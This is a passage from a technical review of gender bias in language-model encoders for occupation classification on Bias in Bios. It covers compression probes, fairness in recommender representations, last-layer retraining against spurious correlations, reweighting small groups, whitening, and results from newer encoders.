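Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured compression on Bias in Bios at every layer of several encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, a newer model for document search. In each encoder, gender became harder to extract through the early and middle layers, then much easier towards the end. Compression was highest in the last layer, which usually supplies the classifier's input.

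Removing this information was difficult after pretraining. Counterfactual augmentation reduced the compression of BERT's large version from 23.1 to 12.0 when used during pretraining, but only to 20.3 when used afterwards. Bias in the output could also fall while gender information in the encoder increased. Additional training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, improved BERT's scores on three tests of stereotyped or gendered word choice but raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6.

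Fine-tuning on occupations had a larger effect. It greatly reduced compression, especially in the last layers, often to below that of a network that had started from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer, and they recommend that future debiasing focus more on that layer.

The recommendation fits the other evidence, but the inference is weak because it relies on compression, with no comparison to TPR gaps. A network with random weights is also a poor standard for having little gender information, because even random weights turn texts with "she" and texts with "he" into different vectors. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.6 for an untrained RoBERTa. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced RoBERTa's compression from 10.1 to 4.1, below the untrained level, yet the classifier still had TPR gaps that averaged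 8.5 points per occupation. The encoder evidently still passed on enough gender information for the classification layer to use.

### The same question in recommender systems

The most direct recent test of whether probes can replace measuring output comes from research on film recommendation. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) studied systems that turn a person's viewing history into a vector and then recommend 40 films. They trained one classifier to predict gender or age group from the vector and others to predict it from the recommendations. They scored all the classifiers with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

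The best classifier for the recommendations was often very simple. It calculated the share of each film's viewers who belonged to the smaller group, then used the median across a person's 40 films. More complex neural networks sometimes missed differences that this method found, so a low score from a single classifier does not prove that the recommendations are free of gender information.

Methods that removed information from the vectors also made the recommendations for different groups more alike. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people, the recommendations contained almost no information about gender or age once the AUC for the vectors fell to about 0.6. Lowering the AUC further would probably have made the recommendations less accurate without making them fairer.

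But the AUC for the vectors did not reliably show which method was fairer. Two methods could have the same AUC and still differ clearly in how much their recommendations revealed about gender. In one artificial dataset, a method that edits people's viewing histories left the AUC about 0.04 higher than adversarial training did, although the differences in the recommendations were similar. On MovieLens, the result was reversed. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the AUC for the vectors is at best an upper limit on how far gender can influence the recommendations, and advise using it only alongside measures of the output.

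Vassøy and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies reported vectors with no recoverable gender information. Those studies often tested people who were already in the training data, so a model could learn to hide each person's gender individually. For new people, gender was still partly recoverable from the vectors produced by Vassøy and colleagues' best method, with an AUC of about 0.6. Their output measure is closer to independence than to the TPR gap, because it compares which recommendations women and men receive, not how well those recommendations suit them.

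## When the encoder limits what a new classification layer can do

Balanced training closed only part of the TPR gap, and some of the rest may come from the encoder. A linear layer can reweight the features in the representation, but it cannot recover information about a person's occupation that the encoder has discarded or merged with gender.

Most research on this limit concerns spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier for bird photographs may rely on the background because most pictures of ducks show water. The background is a spurious feature, while the bird's shape is a core feature, meaning one that indicates the label itself. In occupation prediction, gender is the spurious feature and the description of the person's work is the core feature.

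### Last-layer retraining

The best-known test of how far a new layer can go comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way on the original data.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the classification layer.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples and subsample it until every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.
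4. Train a new linear layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the weights, which uses more examples from the larger groups. The examples must be held out because retraining on data the encoder has already seen worked less well.

The Waterbirds benchmark consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, about 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, the smallest of which has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least well.

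| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
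| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, which favours a classifier that uses the spurious feature. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do better on the worst-off group, had worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. It was clearly better than the new layer only on MultiNLI, even though it needs group labels for all of the training data.

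### Why a new layer is often enough

A new layer can succeed only if the encoder has learned the core features despite the spurious ones. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds models on birds against a plain grey background. A model trained on the original data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model trained on balanced data did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. Even a model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

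These encoders had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. A second experiment avoids this problem. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, and the harder picture determines the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a linear layer retrained on balanced data could still recover the harder picture's label almost as well as a model trained without the digits. When the digit always matched the label, the original models had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A retrained layer still did well if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. The encoder failed to learn the lower picture's features well only when the digit was both perfectly predictive and much simpler.

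In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how core and spurious features coexist in small networks trained on artificial data. Some neurons specialised in the core feature and others in the spurious one. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons, which the network had kept even after it learned the core feature. But the network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated. With limited data, this made the final model worse, so unbalanced training can also harm the encoder.

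### When the core features are noisier than the spurious ones

Last-layer retraining can also fail when the correlation is imperfect. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that the result depends on how noisy the core features are compared with the spurious ones. They analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. In their training data,

label = core signal + core noise

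spurious feature = label + spurious noise

Both the core signal and the spurious feature are imperfect guides to the label, so the network combines them and relies more on the less noisy one. The loss is lowest when the share of the weight on the core signal is

α = (variance of spurious noise) / (variance of core noise + variance of spurious noise)

In the test data, the spurious feature no longer depends on the label and is only noise. Suppose the encoder compresses its input into a single number, with weight α on the core signal and 1 − α on the spurious feature. A new layer can restore the core signal to full strength by dividing by α, but this also magnifies the noise from the spurious feature.

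If the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious noise has variance 4, then α is 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 adds (0.2/0.8)² × 4 = 0.25 to the unavoidable squared error of 1, a 25% increase. If the variances are swapped, α is 0.2 and the same correction adds (0.8/0.2)² × 1 = 16 to an unavoidable error of 4. The layer can reduce the added error by correcting only partially, but then it underuses the core signal.

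For encoders with more than one feature, Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is smaller, the error after retraining approaches at most

(1 + variance of core noise / variance of spurious noise) × the lowest possible error

They prove that the error can stay far above the minimum when the core noise is larger. Waterbirds is a favourable case, since by their account its core features have no noise and its backgrounds have 5%. In their experiments with stacked images, they added noise to the core feature until it was noisier than the spurious one. A new layer then did better on the pretrained features than on the features produced by ordinary training, so ordinary training had made the encoder worse.

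The proposed remedy is to learn some features without using the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 to 4.1 points over other methods on three datasets. The theory assumes unlimited data and a linear encoder, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### When the encoder mixes the features

A linear layer can separate mixed features if the encoder provides enough different mixtures. Suppose one neuron computes "core plus spurious" and another computes "core minus spurious". Adding them cancels the spurious part. If the encoder provides only the first neuron, no choice of weights can remove the spurious part and keep the core part.

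Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such mixtures in a classifier of skin cancer images. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers therefore pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test data.

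| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining identified many more cancers, but it misclassified more of the benign images without a patch. Le and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. The new layer had switched off neurons that responded only to patches, but it still used some that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. Le and colleagues conclude that the classifier remained susceptible to the spurious correlation.

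The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it rests on a few example images and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. After retraining, accuracy was higher on patched images in both classes, so the accuracies do not show a simple bias towards calling patched images benign. The new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. It was also trained on only about 240 images, so a lack of data could explain some of its errors.

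*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies one way an encoder can mix features. Many image classifiers compute features for each part of an image and then average them into one vector, which merges features that were in separate places. On images combining an object with a handwritten digit, retraining the last layer raised a score for reliance on the object from 69.9% to 81.6%. Also retraining the last convolutional layer, which comes before the averaging, raised it to 85.7%. Text classifiers also compress a sequence of vectors into one, so a pronoun and a job description that were separate in the biography may be merged in the representation.

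### What the balance of the new data contributes

Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the new data was as unbalanced as the original. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was related to "neural collapse", in which long training draws the vectors of each class towards a single point. In that case, the larger groups would dominate these points, but the vectors of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them could give a fairer layer.

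Their experiments did not support this. They trained image and text classifiers on four benchmarks and found no clear collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. The margin between a group's examples and the decision boundary also did not reliably predict the group's accuracy.

Experiments with different group mixes showed that balance explained the results much better. When the total amount of data stayed constant, retraining the last layer on a given mix gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole model on that mix. The two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The frozen RoBERTa experiment fits this pattern, since its layer trained on balanced data had TPR gaps almost as small as those of a model fine-tuned on balanced biographies. But on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

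The choice of encoder still matters. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) save several versions of an encoder during training, fit a balanced linear layer to each, and keep the pair with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. An encoder that performs poorly with its original layer can perform best with a balanced one. Their full method reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, but it also changes how the encoder learns, so the choice of encoder does not account for the whole improvement. A developer comparing encoders for occupation prediction could likewise fit a balanced layer to each before measuring TPR gaps.

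### How much weight a small group needs

If one class has four times as many examples as another, ordinary reweighting gives each example of the smaller class a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when the layer has many inputs relative to its training data. They study two classes whose vectors are normally distributed, and a linear layer with a squared-error loss. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of examples, and π and 1 − π the shares of the smaller and larger class. The weight that makes the two error rates equal is

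(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · (d/n) / (2π − d/n)

The first term is the usual weight, and the second is a correction that disappears as n grows. The correction is probably needed because the layer overfits the few examples of the smaller class, so its training loss understates its errors on new ones.

With π = 0.2 and d/n = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, their equations give these error rates:

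| Training | Error in the smaller class | Error in the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Corrected weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The corrected weight closes the gap, but mostly by raising the error in the larger class. Subsampling also closes the gap, but its errors are much higher because it discards data.

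The formula works only if d/n is less than 2π. Multiplying both sides by n/2 shows that the smaller class must have more than d/2 examples. Below that number, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs, counting only the two or three dimensions that carried 99% of the variation in the vectors. When they retrained on 20 celebrity photographs to recognise straight hair, the corrected weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual weight. With 1,000 photographs, the correction was negligible and the usual weight was still not the best, perhaps because the test images differed slightly from the retraining images.

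### Whitening the representations

A layer may also favour spurious features because of their scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the penalty on large weights that developers often add to the training loss. Let λ(k) be the variance of the vectors along direction k, and v(k) the layer's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one. The penalty is then proportional to

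Σ v(k)² / λ(k), with the sum over all directions k

The penalty is therefore smaller when the layer relies on a direction with large variance. If the vectors' variance is 25 times as large along a gender direction as along an occupation direction, giving gender the same influence on the scores as occupation adds only 1/25 as much penalty. Even without a penalty, gradient descent similarly favors high-variance directions when the layer can separate the training classes perfectly.

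Whitening removes this preference without needing labels for the spurious feature. It subtracts the average vector, then transforms the vectors so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear layer by 13.5 points. It also improved results significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature there. When Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with deep feature reweighting, it helped further on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on the other two datasets.

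Whitening would probably do less for occupation classifiers. A linear layer can undo any whitening by choosing different weights, so predictions stay the same if there is no penalty and training reaches the lowest possible loss. A layer trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies with a small penalty comes close to these conditions, since it cannot classify every biography correctly. Whitening could still matter for a layer trained on a small balanced subset, where overfitting is more likely and developers need a stronger penalty. Any benefit would also depend on gender accounting for a lot of the variation in the vectors. A probe that easily recovers gender does not show this, because a direction with low variance can still separate women from men clearly.

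### What carries over to occupation prediction

In some ways, occupation prediction is an easier case than these benchmarks. Every occupation in Bias in Bios includes both women and men, and even dietitians are 7% men. Gender alone is also a poor predictor of which of 28 occupations a person has, while a layer that also uses the rest of the biography is right more than 80% of the time. An encoder fine-tuned on the original biographies should therefore learn the core features well, by the reasoning of Ye and colleagues.

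A direct test of whether the encoder limits a new classification layer would fine-tune the encoder on the original biographies and then train the new layer on balanced ones. None of the experiments on Bias in Bios described so far did this. Orgad and colleagues did the reverse, training a new layer on the original data with a debiased encoder. Their frozen RoBERTa had never been trained on occupation labels, so its limits come from pretraining. A linear layer on its frozen vectors was 3.7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so either some information about occupations was missing from the vectors or a linear layer couldn't use it.

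The small size of some groups is a more serious obstacle. The image benchmarks have four groups, whereas 28 occupations and two genders make 56. The training data has 88 female rappers and about 180 male dietitians, while RoBERTa's vectors have 768 dimensions. Under Stromberg and colleagues' condition, the smaller class would need more than 384 examples. This is only a rough guide, because they weight two classes rather than women and men within many occupations, and the vectors may have far fewer useful dimensions. But it suggests that weights based on group sizes alone may leave a gap in the smallest groups. Averaging layers trained on different balanced subsets, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, would use more of the male rappers, but every subset would contain the same 88 female rappers.

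Gender is also harder to separate from occupation than a background is from the object in a photograph. A photograph of a duck can have any background, but a word such as "midwife" both indicates the person's work and suggests a woman. Balancing the data does not remove such differences in wording.

### Newer and larger encoders

More recent encoders still leave gender in the representation. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared nine encoders on 24,000 artificial job applications, which combine a short biography with data such as education and experience. They trained a small neural network to predict gender from the biography's vector and the other data.

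| Encoder | Gender accuracy, original biographies | Gender accuracy, scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (averaged word vectors) | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, base version | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| BERT, base version | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

The dataset has equal numbers of women and men, so guessing gender would be right about 50% of the time. Gender was easiest to predict from the output of OpenAI's larger model in both versions of the text. The signal that remains after scrubbing must come largely from other wording, and a better encoder may pick up more of these weak clues. The experiment gives no TPR gaps because it predicted suitability scores instead of occupations.

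*Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Bias in Bios with the older BERT. In a two-dimensional map of BERT's vectors for scrubbed biographies, painters and accountants each split into two groups by gender. The real separation is probably less clean, because such maps can exaggerate the distance between groups and probes on scrubbed biographies have predicted gender correctly only about 69% of the time.

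Removing gender information after encoding may also be less effective with larger models. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) compared a multilingual version of BERT with Mistral, a much larger model, on biographies in several languages. The best of three standard erasure methods reduced bias by an average of 2.4% for BERT and 0.6% for Mistral. These methods change the vectors rather than the balance of the training data, so the result does not show how well a classification layer retrained on balanced data would work with Mistral.

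Other recent work on Bias in Bios prompts a language model instead of training a layer, which can be much less accurate. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, prompting the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 47.1% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the linear layer on RoBERTa. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, prompting Llama-3.1 gave 72.4% accuracy, and asking the model to correct its own bias lowered the RMS gap only from 28.5 to 25.9 points.

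None of these studies trains a gender-balanced linear layer on a large language model's vectors and measures the TPR gaps. A larger encoder should narrow the gaps if its vectors contain clearer evidence of occupation, because fewer biographies would be borderline. But larger encoders also tend to produce longer vectors, and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096 dimensions. If all of these dimensions mattered, the rough condition for equal error rates would require more than 2,048 people in the smaller group, and the training data has only about 1,270 female surgeons.
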